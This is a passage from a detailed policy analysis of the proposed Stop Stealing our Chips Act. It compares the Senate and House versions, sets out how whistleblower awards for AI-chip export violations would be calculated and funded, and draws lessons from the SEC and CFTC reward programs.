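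Sharing a tip like the manager's abroad could help Singapore's police trace servers beyond their border, or help Malaysia's police search a warehouse that BIS cannot enter. It could also expose the manager to officials who might tell his employer or prosecute him for taking the records. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring Commerce to get his consent before sharing his name abroad.

### How the versions differ

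Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, sponsors the House bill. His original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, was already more favorable to tipsters than the Senate's in several ways. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill in April 2026. In June, Kean offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill. This version may include the committee's changes.

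| | Senate, introduced April 2025 | House, introduced November 2025 | Senate, passed May 2026 | House, offered June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must Commerce pay eligible tipsters? | No ("may") | Yes ("shall") | No ("may") | Yes ("shall") |
| Fine needed for an award | Any | Over $1 million | Any | Over $1 million |
| Lists that exclude a tipster | Sanctions | Sanctions, Denied Persons, Entity | Sanctions, Denied Persons, Entity | Sanctions, Denied Persons |
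| Oath needed for an award | No | No | Yes | No |
| Updates to the tipster | Every 30 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Protects people who report only to their employer | Almost certainly not | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Awards for other agencies' cases based on the tip | No | At Commerce's discretion | No | At Commerce's discretion |

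The most important difference is that only the House versions use "shall" instead of "may," which requires the government to pay for a successful tip. Someone deciding whether to risk a career on a report wants that assurance.

The Senate text is better for people who know about small cases because, unlike the House text, it has no $1 million threshold. Civil fines are usually capped at twice the sale's value, so a single sale would have to exceed $500,000, the price of about 20 H100s, to produce a fine above the House threshold. The threshold would spare Commerce from processing claims over minor fines, but people would have no financial reason to report a dealer who sells one or two servers at a time, even if they know who supplies the dealer.

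The House versions would cover violations that happen before the bill becomes law, as long as the tipster reports them afterward. This gives people who know about smuggling now a reason to wait until then to report it. The Senate text does not address earlier violations, and its oath requirement would probably exclude most tips people have already sent.

Kean's June version also gives Commerce 180 days instead of 120 to start the program, and expressly authorizes it to write regulations. Commerce could use that authority to define which compliance staff the bar covers, or when the 120-day wait must end. It could also consider other factors when setting the size of an award, which might let it pay a guilty tipster less than an innocent one.

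### The bill in Congress

Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Senate bill on April 10, 2025. Kean and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) on November 28.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026, after adopting an amendment from Representative Bill Huizenga by voice vote. The committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) does not name the member who voted no. The same day, the committee unanimously approved two other bills that could make rewards more valuable. One would raise civil penalties under ECRA, and the other would give the government ten years to bring export cases.

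The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, without the usual committee vote or a recorded floor vote. On May 20, Senator John Barrasso asked his colleagues to take it from the Banking Committee, replace its text with a new version from Rounds and pass it, and nobody objected (Congressional Record, 2026). This shows that no senator disliked the bill enough to block it, which is weaker evidence of support than 100 recorded votes would be.

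FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page lists the April committee vote as the last action on the House bill. The full House does not appear to have voted on either chamber's version since, and the bill was not law as of December 5, 2026.

Kean tried to attach his bill to the defense bill but does not appear to have succeeded. Because Congress passes the defense bill every year, members often add measures to it that might not get a vote of their own. The House passed its version in July. The amendment listed under Kean's name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* summary concerns counter-drone technology for the Army.

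The Senate's defense bill became the main vehicle for other chip measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* urged Congress to keep three of them: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. AI OVERWATCH would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and MATCH would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of chip measures for the bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

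Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act is not one of the three. Negotiators could still add it, but none of these reports suggests that they plan to.

The House could also pass the Senate bill without changes and send it to the president. This is the fastest route, but it would leave awards discretionary and would not protect people who report only to their employers. If the House substituted Kean's text, the Senate would have to vote again.

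The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the House and Senate have not both passed the bill in identical form by then, it expires. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and neither the 43–1 committee vote nor the Senate's passage would carry over.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters mainly argue that existing controls do not stop smuggling and that BIS needs better information. After the Senate vote, Rounds said that China was still smuggling American chips despite extensive US measures, according to Fang's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). He expects rewards to strengthen BIS enforcement. The House bill's cosponsors include Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party,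 welcomed the Foreign Affairs Committee's approval of the bill and several related ones.

IAPS presents the bill as a copy of the SEC's successful whistleblower program, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The comparison is fair for the percentage that tipsters receive and the protection against retaliation, but less fair for the awards themselves, because the Senate text makes them discretionary, while the SEC must pay tipsters who qualify. The law firm whistleblower.law also describes rewards as a practical tool that has worked in other areas of enforcement, but it has a financial interest in the bill, which would bring new clients to lawyers like its own.

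No company or trade group appears to have publicly opposed the bill. But a July report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who sponsors AI OVERWATCH, described significant industry opposition to all three measures in the defense bill. One likely reason is that AI OVERWATCH and MATCH would end sales that are now legal, while a reward program would mainly hurt companies that break existing rules.

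Another reward bill, H.R. 6302, appeared in the House three days before Kean's. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 6302 (119th)*, it would pay for tips about violations of the defense export controls that the State Department enforces. It mostly complements Kean's bill. Someone who reported a smuggled missile part might earn a reward under H.R. 6302, but someone who reported smuggled Nvidia servers would not, because BIS controls their export.

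## How an award would be calculated and funded

Under the Senate text, an award would be a share of the money that the government actually receives from the violator:

**award = share (10 to 30 percent) × collected penalty**

Commerce would set the share by judging how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The U.S. Senate did not weight these factors or set a starting point, whereas FinCEN proposes to presume the full 30 percent in smaller cases. The 30 percent ceiling applies to the total paid out of one fine, so two tipsters would share the same maximum that one could receive alone.

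People who report together would split an award equally, even if one supplied the shipping records and the other only confirmed a date. Reporting separately is risky because the second person's information might no longer be original if the first person had already given it to Commerce. Kean's original House bill would let Commerce decide how to divide the money, whether people reported the same case together or separately. The Senate text has no rule for separate reports.

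### Two cases with similar fines

The Applied Materials settlement shows how much a tip about a large exporter could be worth. According to BIS (2026), the company shipped ion implanters, machines used to make chips, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without a license. The fine was $252.5 million (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials*, 2026).

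If a tip had led to this fine, the award under the Senate text would have been between $25.25 million and $75.75 million. Two people who reported together would each have received between $12.6 million and $37.9 million.

Applied Materials has a strong reason to pay because BIS also imposed a three-year export ban, which is suspended for as long as the company meets its payment and audit obligations, according to LexBlog. Applied Materials (2026) announced that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their investigations without action, so the whole sum is a civil fine and would count toward an award.

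Suppose a reseller in Malaysia diverts $100 million of servers to China. BIS could fine it up to $200 million. But the reseller rents its warehouse and its owners have moved the profits elsewhere, so the US government can collect only $2 million.

| | Applied Materials | Malaysian reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the illegal sales | $126 million | $100 million |
| Fine | $252.5 million | $200 million |
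| Collected penalty | $252.5 million | $2 million |
| Award at 10 percent | $25.25 million | $200,000 |
| Award at 30 percent | $75.75 million | $600,000 |

The two fines are similar, but the reseller's employee would receive less than a hundredth as much. The bill to raise civil fines that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April could increase the award in a case like Applied Materials, but a higher legal maximum would not help the reseller's employee, because the reseller would still have only $2 million.

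Grunewald says the most notable concern about a reward program is violators with no US presence. He replies that many companies in the chip trade are large, and that even foreign ones often have US assets, customers or banks. His main foreign example is TSMC. IAPS calculates that whoever exposed TSMC's production for Huawei could have earned $300 million, but this assumes that BIS fines TSMC $1 billion, that the company pays in full and that Commerce grants the maximum share.

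The reseller's employee could earn much more if his evidence also implicated the US company that built the servers. If he had emails showing that the builder knew where the servers were going, and the builder paid a $100 million fine, his award would be $10 million to $30 million. But if the reseller had deceived the builder, as prosecutors allege in the Aperia case, the builder might not be fined.

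The formula also makes it hard to profit from staging a violation. Grunewald points out that if conspirators arranged a violation and one of them reported it, they would pay the whole fine and get back at most 30 percent. An employee could still profit by luring his employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no case of this in other programs.

### Seized servers and forfeited profits

The Senate text is inconsistent about forfeiture. It requires Commerce to create a program for people whose information leads to fines or to the forfeiture of seized property. But the clause that authorizes awards covers only information that leads to a fine, and the award is a percentage of that fine.

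Suppose a clerk at a freight forwarder warns BIS about $20 million of servers on a dock in California. BIS seizes them, and the government keeps them. The exporter is a shell company with no money, so BIS doesn't fine it. The clerk's tip stopped the diversion, but he gets nothing because an award is 10 to 30 percent of the fine. If the servers' value counted, he could receive $2 million to $6 million. Commerce could argue that the program's stated purpose allows it to pay him anyway, but the formula would still produce an award of zero.

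The U.S. Senate's original bill of April 2025 did not mention forfeiture. The later version added forfeiture to the program's purpose but did not change the rules on awards. Kean's original bill covers forfeiture only if the proceeds go into the program's fund, but the bill lists only fines as deposits into that fund, so the forfeiture provision appears to have no effect.

Even the Senate's statement of purpose leaves out the forfeitures most likely to matter in smuggling prosecutions. It refers to a section of the U.S. Code on civil forfeiture, which covers property that BIS officers have seized, but not to the separate section on what convicted smugglers must forfeit.

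BIS does not publish separate totals for chip smuggling, but its cases from the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 suggest that this gap is large. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists seven people sentenced that year for violating ECRA or conspiring to do so, none of whom had smuggled AI chips. The courts fined none of the seven but ordered three to forfeit a total of about $4.7 million. Nearly all of that came from Oleg Patsulya, who sent aircraft parts to Russia. Under the Senate text, a tip about any of the seven would have earned nothing unless BIS had also imposed a civil fine.

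The chip cases now in court could turn out the same way. ECRA caps criminal fines at $1 million per violation, while the proceeds from the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case could be far larger.

### Criminal fines and the money for crime victims

The award formula applies to any fine imposed under ECRA, which seems to include criminal fines. But it would exclude many fines in export cases because prosecutors often bring charges under other laws. In 2025, the chip design software company Cadence received a $78.5 million criminal fine for conspiring to break the export rules. This fine would not have counted because prosecutors charged Cadence under the general federal conspiracy law.

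Cadence also agreed to a civil fine of $95.3 million, but BIS suspended half of it until the company paid the criminal fine. If BIS never collected the suspended half, an award would have been based on only $47.7 million, giving the tipster $4.8 million to $14.3 million.

It is also unclear whether criminal fines could help pay for awards. Federal law sends almost all of them to an account that supports crime victims. The U.S. Code's *Crime Victims Fund* section lists a few exceptions, such as certain fines for harming endangered species. The Senate text amends the Victims of Crime Act to add the Export Compliance Accountability Fund to these exceptions. Taken alone, this amendment would let criminal export fines go to the new fund instead of the victims' account.

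But the Senate also added a clause that keeps any money due to the Crime Victims Fund out of the new fund. This makes the two provisions circular, because a criminal fine goes to the Crime Victims Fund unless it is payable to the new fund, which in turn depends on whether it is due to the Crime Victims Fund.

Criminal fines would probably still go to the victims' fund, because the new fund can receive only fines that the commerce secretary collects in cases the secretary brings, and the Justice Department brings criminal cases. IAPS noticed this limit and suggested letting criminal fines into the new fund. Kean's original bill, by contrast, provides that nothing in it may reduce the money for victims.

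The Senate text also protects a fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism. That fund receives certain criminal fines and forfeitures from sanctions cases involving state sponsors of terrorism, as the Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* explains. The protection could matter if smugglers sent servers on to Iran, but not if the servers stayed in China, which is not on the US list of state sponsors.

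Congress could fix the forfeiture gap by counting forfeited property toward awards, but another account might lose money. GAO, the congressional watchdog, warned of the same problem in *U.S. Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund* (2024), which examined proposals to give terrorism victims more money. One option could have reduced deposits to a Treasury fund that helps pay for investigations.

### The Export Compliance Accountability Fund

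The legislation would put only fines from cases that began because of a whistleblower's original information, or depended on it, into the new fund. This is narrower than Senator Mark Warner's (2026) description of the fund as "financed by fines collected from export control violations." The fine on Applied Materials, for example, would have gone to the Treasury as usual unless a tip had led to it.

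Commerce could spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it, both on awards and on program costs such as investigating reports, training staff in confidentiality and maintaining the portal. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the rest on export enforcement in general. IAPS recommended stating clearly that awards come before the program's other costs, but the Senate text does not.

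At the end of each fiscal year, Commerce must transfer any remaining money to the Treasury's general fund, except for the estimated cost of outstanding awards. The original Senate bill had no such exception. Under that version, if a company paid its fine in September and Commerce approved the award the following March, the money could already have been transferred.

| | Senate, introduced April 2025 | House, Kean's original bill (2025) | Senate, passed May 2026 |
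|---|---|---|---|
| Fines that go into the fund | Those from tips | Those from tips | Those from tips, except money due to victims' funds |
| Money kept at year's end | None | $100 million or the cost of pending awards, whichever is greater | Estimated cost of outstanding awards |
| Source of start-up money | BIS's existing budget | Not specified, except for publicity | BIS's existing budget |

The fund should usually be able to afford awards for civil fines, because each fine would bring in at least three times the award it produced. That makes a shortage like the one at the CFTC's fund less likely. Paying for staff is harder. The Senate version could not save money from a good year to pay investigators in a bad one, but Kean's $100 million reserve would allow this.

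Until the first deposit arrives, BIS would have to pay for the program from its existing budget. Grunewald and IAPS argue that this period would be short because BIS already collects substantial penalties every year, which would let the program grow within a year or two. But under all of these versions, only those penalties that resulted from tips would go into the fund.

The first large deposit could take years. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipments in July 2022 and settled in February 2026. At that pace, a tip in early 2027 about shipments that had just ended would not bring in a fine until the second half of 2030. As IAPS says, the bill needs no new appropriation, but BIS would have to take money from its other work until that money arrived.

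### How much BIS collects

BIS's penalties vary widely from year to year. IAPS calculates that since fiscal 2011 the annual total, including criminal penalties, has ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. The highest total reflects a case against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Grunewald found a median of only $13 million, adjusted for inflation, in data going back to 1996.

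BIS reports about $16 million in penalties for calendar year 2024 and $324 million for 2025. Two-thirds of the 2025 figure was criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, most of which would not count toward awards. Civil fines came to $108 million.

A few large settlements account for most of the money. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years for selling drives to Huawei. Cadence's $95.3 million made up 88 percent of BIS's civil fines in fiscal 2025. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Torres Trade Law, 2026) reports that BIS settled in 2026 with Exyte, an engineering company, and Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has said civil penalties in 2026 had already doubled from the year before. The Applied Materials fine alone was large enough to double them.

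Most fines are much smaller. BIS imposed ten civil fines for export violations in fiscal 2025, with a median of about $1.1 million. A tip leading to a fine of that size would earn $110,000 to $330,000. Five of the ten were below $1 million, so tips about them would have earned nothing under the House versions. None of the ten was for smuggling AI chips.

### Would the program pay for itself?

IAPS argues that the program would probably generate more in penalties than it cost. It notes that a single fine in one of the reported chip smuggling cases, each worth more than $100 million, could have exceeded BIS's 2025 budget of $191 million. However, BIS might not collect the full amount of a fine it imposes. The Malaysian reseller's $200 million fine would also exceed the budget, but the government would keep at most $1.8 million after paying the award.

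The program would make money if the additional fines it produced, minus the awards, exceeded its running costs. For example, if it cost $5 million a year to run and paid 30 percent awards, it would need about $7.1 million in additional fines each year to break even. A fine as large as the one in the Applied Materials case would leave about $177 million after the largest possible award, enough to run such a program for 35 years.

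Only fines that BIS would not otherwise have collected count as a gain. If BIS would have caught Applied Materials anyway, paying a tipster would have cost the government at least $25 million. The requirement for original information reduces this risk, but BIS could still pay for information it would have found itself a few months later.

Peters argues that export enforcement as a whole already brings in far more than it costs. In fiscal 2025 it had $87 million in funding and produced $192 million in civil and criminal penalties, $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. But almost nine-tenths of the total came from two cases: the Cadence case and a fraud case against a helicopter company and a man who had to forfeit $70 million. The rest of BIS's cases brought in about $30 million, much less than the $87 million in funding.

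A reward program's income would probably be just as uneven. The program could easily lose money for several years and then cover all its costs with one case, so it could plausibly pay for itself over a decade but not in a typical year. That would depend on tips about large exporters that can pay penalties. Tips about small foreign resellers might stop more chips from reaching China but bring in less money than they cost to investigate, and Congress could still decide those tips are worth funding.

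### An agency that keeps its fines

An agency that can spend the fines it collects has a reason to seek more of them, including unjust ones. IAPS takes this objection seriously because the bill would let BIS spend leftover money on general enforcement. It recommends limiting the fund to awards and the program's core functions. It argues that BIS's existing penalties far exceed these costs, so the bureau would have no reason to pursue companies more aggressively than it already does.

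This reply has the same flaw as the argument about start-up money. Because only fines from tips enter the fund, BIS would need a steady supply of these fines to pay the program's staff, however much it collected from other cases. Its incentive to seek them would still be fairly weak, because the Treasury takes what is left each year, so BIS could not build up a large surplus, and no official would personally receive any of the money.

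ECRA also gives companies the right to a hearing before BIS fines them. That right may not restrain BIS much, because companies usually settle. All ten civil fines in fiscal 2025 came from settlements. A company that could lose its right to export may settle even if it has a good defense.

Funding awards from fines could do more harm through its effect on which cases BIS pursues than through any increase in unjust fines. A large exporter that made a licensing mistake can pay millions, while a shell company that smuggled thousands of chips may have no money to pay a fine. Seizing servers or putting a smuggler on the trade blacklist can disrupt smuggling, but neither would bring any money into the fund.

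The fund would also give BIS a reason to underpay tipsters. Under the Senate text, Commerce would decide whether to pay an award and how large to make it, and BIS could use some of the savings for enforcement. For a $100 million fine, refusing a 30 percent award would leave another $30 million in the fund. Kean's bill would require Commerce to pay at least $10 million on the same fine, but BIS would still benefit from choosing 10 percent over 30. If Congress also adopted IAPS's limit on how BIS can use the fund, most of the savings would go to the Treasury, and BIS would have little to gain from a smaller award.

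## How the SEC and CFTC programs have worked in practice

Much of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act's design comes from two programs that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, one run by the SEC for securities violations and one run by the CFTC for commodities and derivatives violations. Both agencies must pay eligible tipsters 10 to 30 percent of the collected penalty. The programs have made some people rich, but they have also kept people waiting for years. In 2021, a single award threatened to leave the CFTC's whistleblower office without money for salaries.

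### From a tip to a payment

A tipster starts by filing a standard form. Enforcement staff may interview him, ask him for documents or never contact him. He can claim a reward only if the agency wins a case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.

This threshold applies to the amount ordered, but the award depends on the amount collected. If a court orders a bankrupt broker to pay $20 million and the SEC collects $100,000, the tipster qualifies but receives at most $30,000. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one person won an award that year for identifying key witnesses and explaining complicated transactions, but received no money because the agency had not collected any.

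After a successful case, the agency posts a "notice of covered action" on its website. Anyone who believes their tip led to the case then has 90 days to apply for an award. Tipsters may have to recognize their own case from the notice, years after they reported it.

The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026) describes how the agency then decides a claim. The Whistleblower Office reviews the claim, checks with the investigators and recommends an award or a denial. A panel of three to five officials issues a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest in writing. The panel then proposes a final decision, which takes effect unless a commissioner asks within 30 days for the full commission to review it. The SEC follows a similar procedure.

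Claimants can appeal a denial to a federal appeals court, but SEC claimants cannot appeal the size of an award between 10 and 30 percent. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. Someone who took a chip smuggling story to the press first would run a similar risk under the Senate bill, because Commerce might learn the facts from the article.

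Both agencies set the award percentage mainly by how important the information was and how much the tipster helped. They can reduce it if the tipster waited too long to report or took part in the violation. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four because the tipster had participated in the misconduct or profited from it.

### The Merrill Lynch case

After the 2008 financial crisis, the brokerage Merrill Lynch used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of its customers' money and trade with it. A brokerage must keep enough cash in a reserve account to repay its customers if it fails, and Merrill's account would have fallen short. Insiders reported the scheme to the SEC. In 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. Two years later, the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers a combined $83 million, as Grunewald recounts.

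The award was 20 percent of the penalty, the middle of the permitted range. The program worked as Congress intended because the insiders understood transactions that looked harmless from outside, and because their employer was a large US company that could pay the penalty. A tip about a major American server builder could work the same way.

Even in this case, the whistleblowers waited two years for their money after Merrill had settled.

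### The latest figures

The two programs differ greatly in size. The figures below are for fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30. The CFTC's total payout, fund balance and countries come from *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* (Schmitt, 2026).

| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | About 27,000 | 1,697 |
| Awards granted | 48 | 3 |
| Cases that produced awards | 31 | 2 |
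| Total awarded | Over $60 million | $4.6 million |
| Awards per thousand tips | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Leading foreign sources of tips | Canada, UK, Italy, Germany, China | Canada, UK |
| Fund balance at year's end | $318.5 million | $212.7 million |

The SEC also denied awards to 275 people, so about one in seven of those who received a final decision got an award. At the CFTC, 203 people applied during the year, but the office was still working through claims from earlier years.

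Most of the SEC's tips came from the United States, though the agency does not give an exact share. China was among the top five foreign sources, so some people there are willing to contact a US agency. Singapore and Malaysia, where many chip resellers operate, were not among the five.

The SEC granted 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

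The CFTC also paid far more in 2026. It awarded ten people more than $150 million between July and September, Newsroom America reported, and in November it awarded another $11 million to 14 people who helped with a single fraud case. That brought its total since 2014 to more than $590 million, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). The total was about $395 million at the end of 2025, so the agency awarded about half as much in 11 months as in all previous years combined.

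### Why awards per thousand tips can mislead

The ratio of 1.8 awards per thousand tips is a poor guide to a tipster's chance of a reward. It compares people who received awards in 2025 with people who filed tips in 2025, and these are mostly different people because an investigation can take years and the claim takes more years after that. A surge in new tips therefore lowers the ratio immediately, even if many of those tips eventually earn awards.

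The CFTC's ratio of awards to tips varies widely from year to year. The agency granted no awards in fiscal 2017, when it received 465 tips. In 2020 it granted 16 awards and received 1,030 tips, or 15.5 awards per thousand tips. A tip's chance of success surely did not change that much in three years.

From fiscal 2012 through December 2025, the CFTC received 11,436 tips and granted 73 awards, or 6.4 per thousand tips. That rate is still too low, because many recent tips have not had time to produce a case. If all 73 awards came from the 4,599 tips received by September 2021, the rate would be about 16 per thousand. This is a rough figure, since some older claims are still pending and some awards may have come from newer tips, but it is probably much closer to the true rate than 1.8 per thousand.

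Even a correct average would be a poor guide to an insider's chances. In fiscal 2025, 73 percent of the CFTC's tips concerned fraud, and the most common complaint was about crypto schemes, in which customers often cannot withdraw their money. Many of these tips presumably came from victims who knew little about how the scheme worked. An employee with internal emails should have a much better chance.

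Chip smuggling has no defrauded customers who would notice and complain, so BIS might receive fewer tips than a financial regulator. However, a larger share of those tips could come from people with inside knowledge.

### Two people and 12,000 tips

Two people filed about 12,000 of the SEC's tips in fiscal 2025, or 44 percent of the total. The same two had filed more than 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the SEC would have made 3.2 awards per thousand tips in fiscal 2025 instead of 1.8.

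Someone has to check each of these tips, at least briefly. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But people claim awards only after a case has ended, so this rule does not stop someone from sending thousands of tips and never claiming an award. Commerce's power under the Senate bill would be more useful, because it applies to the reports themselves.

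### Years of waiting

The CFTC has taken an average of more than two and a half years after the deadline for claims to issue a final order granting an award, not including the investigation or any court case. If BIS took as long to decide claims, and its cases moved at the pace of the Applied Materials case, someone who reported a violation in early 2027 would be paid in about 2033.

Delay makes an award worth less. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $1 million paid in two and a half years is worth about $885,000 today. That loss alone would rarely change anyone's decision to report. The uncertainty matters more, because a tipster who loses his job may wait years without knowing whether he will receive anything. Grunewald argues that long waits have made other whistleblower programs less effective, and the CFTC accepts that delay could discourage people from reporting.

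The CFTC attributes part of the delay to choosing an exact percentage. Its staff had to analyze every factor even when the award was small, and officials sometimes disagreed over a few percentage points. A claimant offered less than 30 percent could then contest the figure, which took more time.

In September 2026 the CFTC approved a rule under which whistleblowers presumptively receive the full 30 percent of the money collected if the award would be $5 million or less, which covers collections of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply to whistleblowers who took part in the violation or, in most cases, to those who waited too long to report it. The agency estimated that about 82 percent of successful claims would qualify. It preferred the rule to hiring more staff.

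The SEC has had a similar rule since December 2020 and reported a year later that the rule had helped speed up claims. The agency was judging its own rule, but the reasoning is sound, since staff who save time on small claims can spend it on large ones.

In early 2026, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn told Schmitt that the CFTC's program was "in crisis," noting that it had granted only $4.6 million in a year while holding $212 million. The CFTC's large awards that summer suggest that the agency had a backlog and had not stopped paying. Still, whistleblowers in the backlog received nothing until their claims were decided.

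### Most of the money goes to a few people

The CFTC's 73 awards through 2025 averaged about $5.4 million, but most people received far less:

| Size of award | Number of awards | Share of all money awarded |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million or less | 52 | 4% |
| Over $2 million, up to $25 million | 19 | About 40% |
| Over $25 million | 2 | 56% |

The SEC's awards are also uneven. Partway through fiscal 2026, the agency had awarded about $88 million to 25 people, but nearly 90 percent of that went to three of them, who received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. Fourteen people received less than $500,000 each, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*.

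This happens because awards are a percentage of penalties, and a few penalties are enormous. The average award is therefore a poor guide to what a typical tipster can expect, and the $50 million payments that make headlines are an even worse guide.

The formula also affects who can find a lawyer. The CFTC notes that whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of the award, so their interest in a case depends on the award's likely size. BIS's median civil fine in fiscal 2025 would have produced an award of at most $330,000. A lawyer who took a third would earn at most $110,000, years later and only if the case succeeded. Law firms that can choose their clients would have good reason to prefer an engineer at a large exporter to a clerk at a small freight forwarder.

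### What has changed since 2025

The SEC awarded $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but only about $60 million to 48 people in 2025. The total fell because the awards were smaller on average, and one or two very large cases can account for a difference of that size.

There are also signs that the SEC has become stricter. Swindler's *Trendlines at the CFTC and SEC Whistleblower Programs* reports that the agency denied awards in 31 orders between April 21 and July 15, 2025. It denied every claim it decided in the last three months of 2025. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency is being stingier, though she also sees continued support for the program. But the 65 awards in fiscal 2026 make it hard to argue that the SEC has turned against whistleblowers.

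A decline in enforcement may matter more in the long run. The SEC lost 17 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). In fiscal 2026 it brought 348 enforcement actions, 22 percent fewer than the year before, and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) notes that the SEC's enforcement leaders say they do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. But tipsters receive a share of the money collected, so fewer penalties will eventually mean fewer awards.

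Because claims take so long, the effect will not be fully visible for several years. Most of the awards in 2026 probably came from cases the SEC brought before the decline. Whether a good tip filed today leads to an award depends on how actively the agency enforces the law several years from now, possibly under a different president. An export tipster would face the same uncertainty, and export rules could also change, as they did when the government began to allow H200 sales to China.

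### The award that threatened the CFTC's office

The CFTC's Customer Protection Fund pays for whistleblower awards, the Whistleblower Office, and an office that teaches customers about fraud. The fund can take in new penalties only when its balance is $100 million or less, and penalties it doesn't take in go to the Treasury.

In 2021 the CFTC was considering an award of almost $200 million to one person, about twice the level at which its whistleblower fund stops taking deposits. The tip had contributed to a CFTC case and to cases by another US regulator and a foreign one. Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC base awards on penalties that other authorities collect because of a tip. That money never enters the CFTC's fund, so the award could be very large compared with what the fund had received.

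Paying the award to the CFTC's most successful tipster could have emptied the fund and left the Whistleblower Office with no money for salaries. The office might have had to send its staff home and stop processing other claims. The law lets the CFTC put more penalties into the fund if it cannot cover an award, but not if it cannot cover staff costs.

In response, Congress passed a law, which President Biden signed in July 2021, letting the CFTC move up to $10 million from the fund into a separate account that could pay for staff and customer education but not for awards. That October the CFTC granted the award, then the largest under either Dodd-Frank program. It makes up about half of all the money the CFTC awarded through 2025.

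The separate account was temporary, and Congress has had to extend it. Before one of the deadlines, Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Whistleblower Program Report Details Record 2024 Fiscal Year* warned that the program risked "financial collapse" if the account expired. In February 2026, whistleblower.law's *The CFTC’s 2025 Whistleblower Report* (2026) still described a "structural funding failure." The risk remains, since the awards from July to September 2026 alone equaled about 70 percent of the fund's balance a year earlier.

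The SEC has avoided this problem. Its Investor Protection Fund can take in penalties until the balance exceeds $300 million, and the SEC pays its whistleblower staff from its ordinary budget. When the SEC awarded $279 million to one person in 2023, its whistleblower office kept operating normally.

### Lessons for an export program

The Senate bill would repeat the CFTC's mistake of paying for awards and staff from the same fund. A single award would be less likely to empty the fund than at the CFTC, because Commerce would not pay awards for other agencies' cases, but funding for staff would still depend on new fines.

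The House versions would let Commerce keep a reserve, but they would let it pay awards for other agencies' cases too. Suppose a tip led to a $10 million fine from BIS and a $500 million fine from the Justice Department. If Commerce counted both, it could award up to $153 million even though only $10 million had entered its fund. Congress could protect the staff by paying them from BIS's regular budget, as the SEC does, or by setting up a permanent version of the CFTC's separate account.

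Dodd-Frank requires agencies to pay tipsters who qualify, which the Senate bill does not. Claims can still fail, and the SEC turned down 275 people in fiscal 2025. An agency can decide that a tip was not original or did not lead to the case. But it cannot refuse to pay if it agrees that the tip met every condition, and a claimant who thinks the decision was wrong can ask a court to review it.

If Congress changed "may" to "shall" without adding a right to appeal, a rejected tipster might have no way to enforce the requirement, because decisions under ECRA are exempt from ordinary court review. Congress could also copy the rule that forbids the CFTC to consider its fund's balance when it sets an award. This would address the worry that BIS might pay tipsters less to keep more for itself, although it would be hard to prove that an official had broken the rule.

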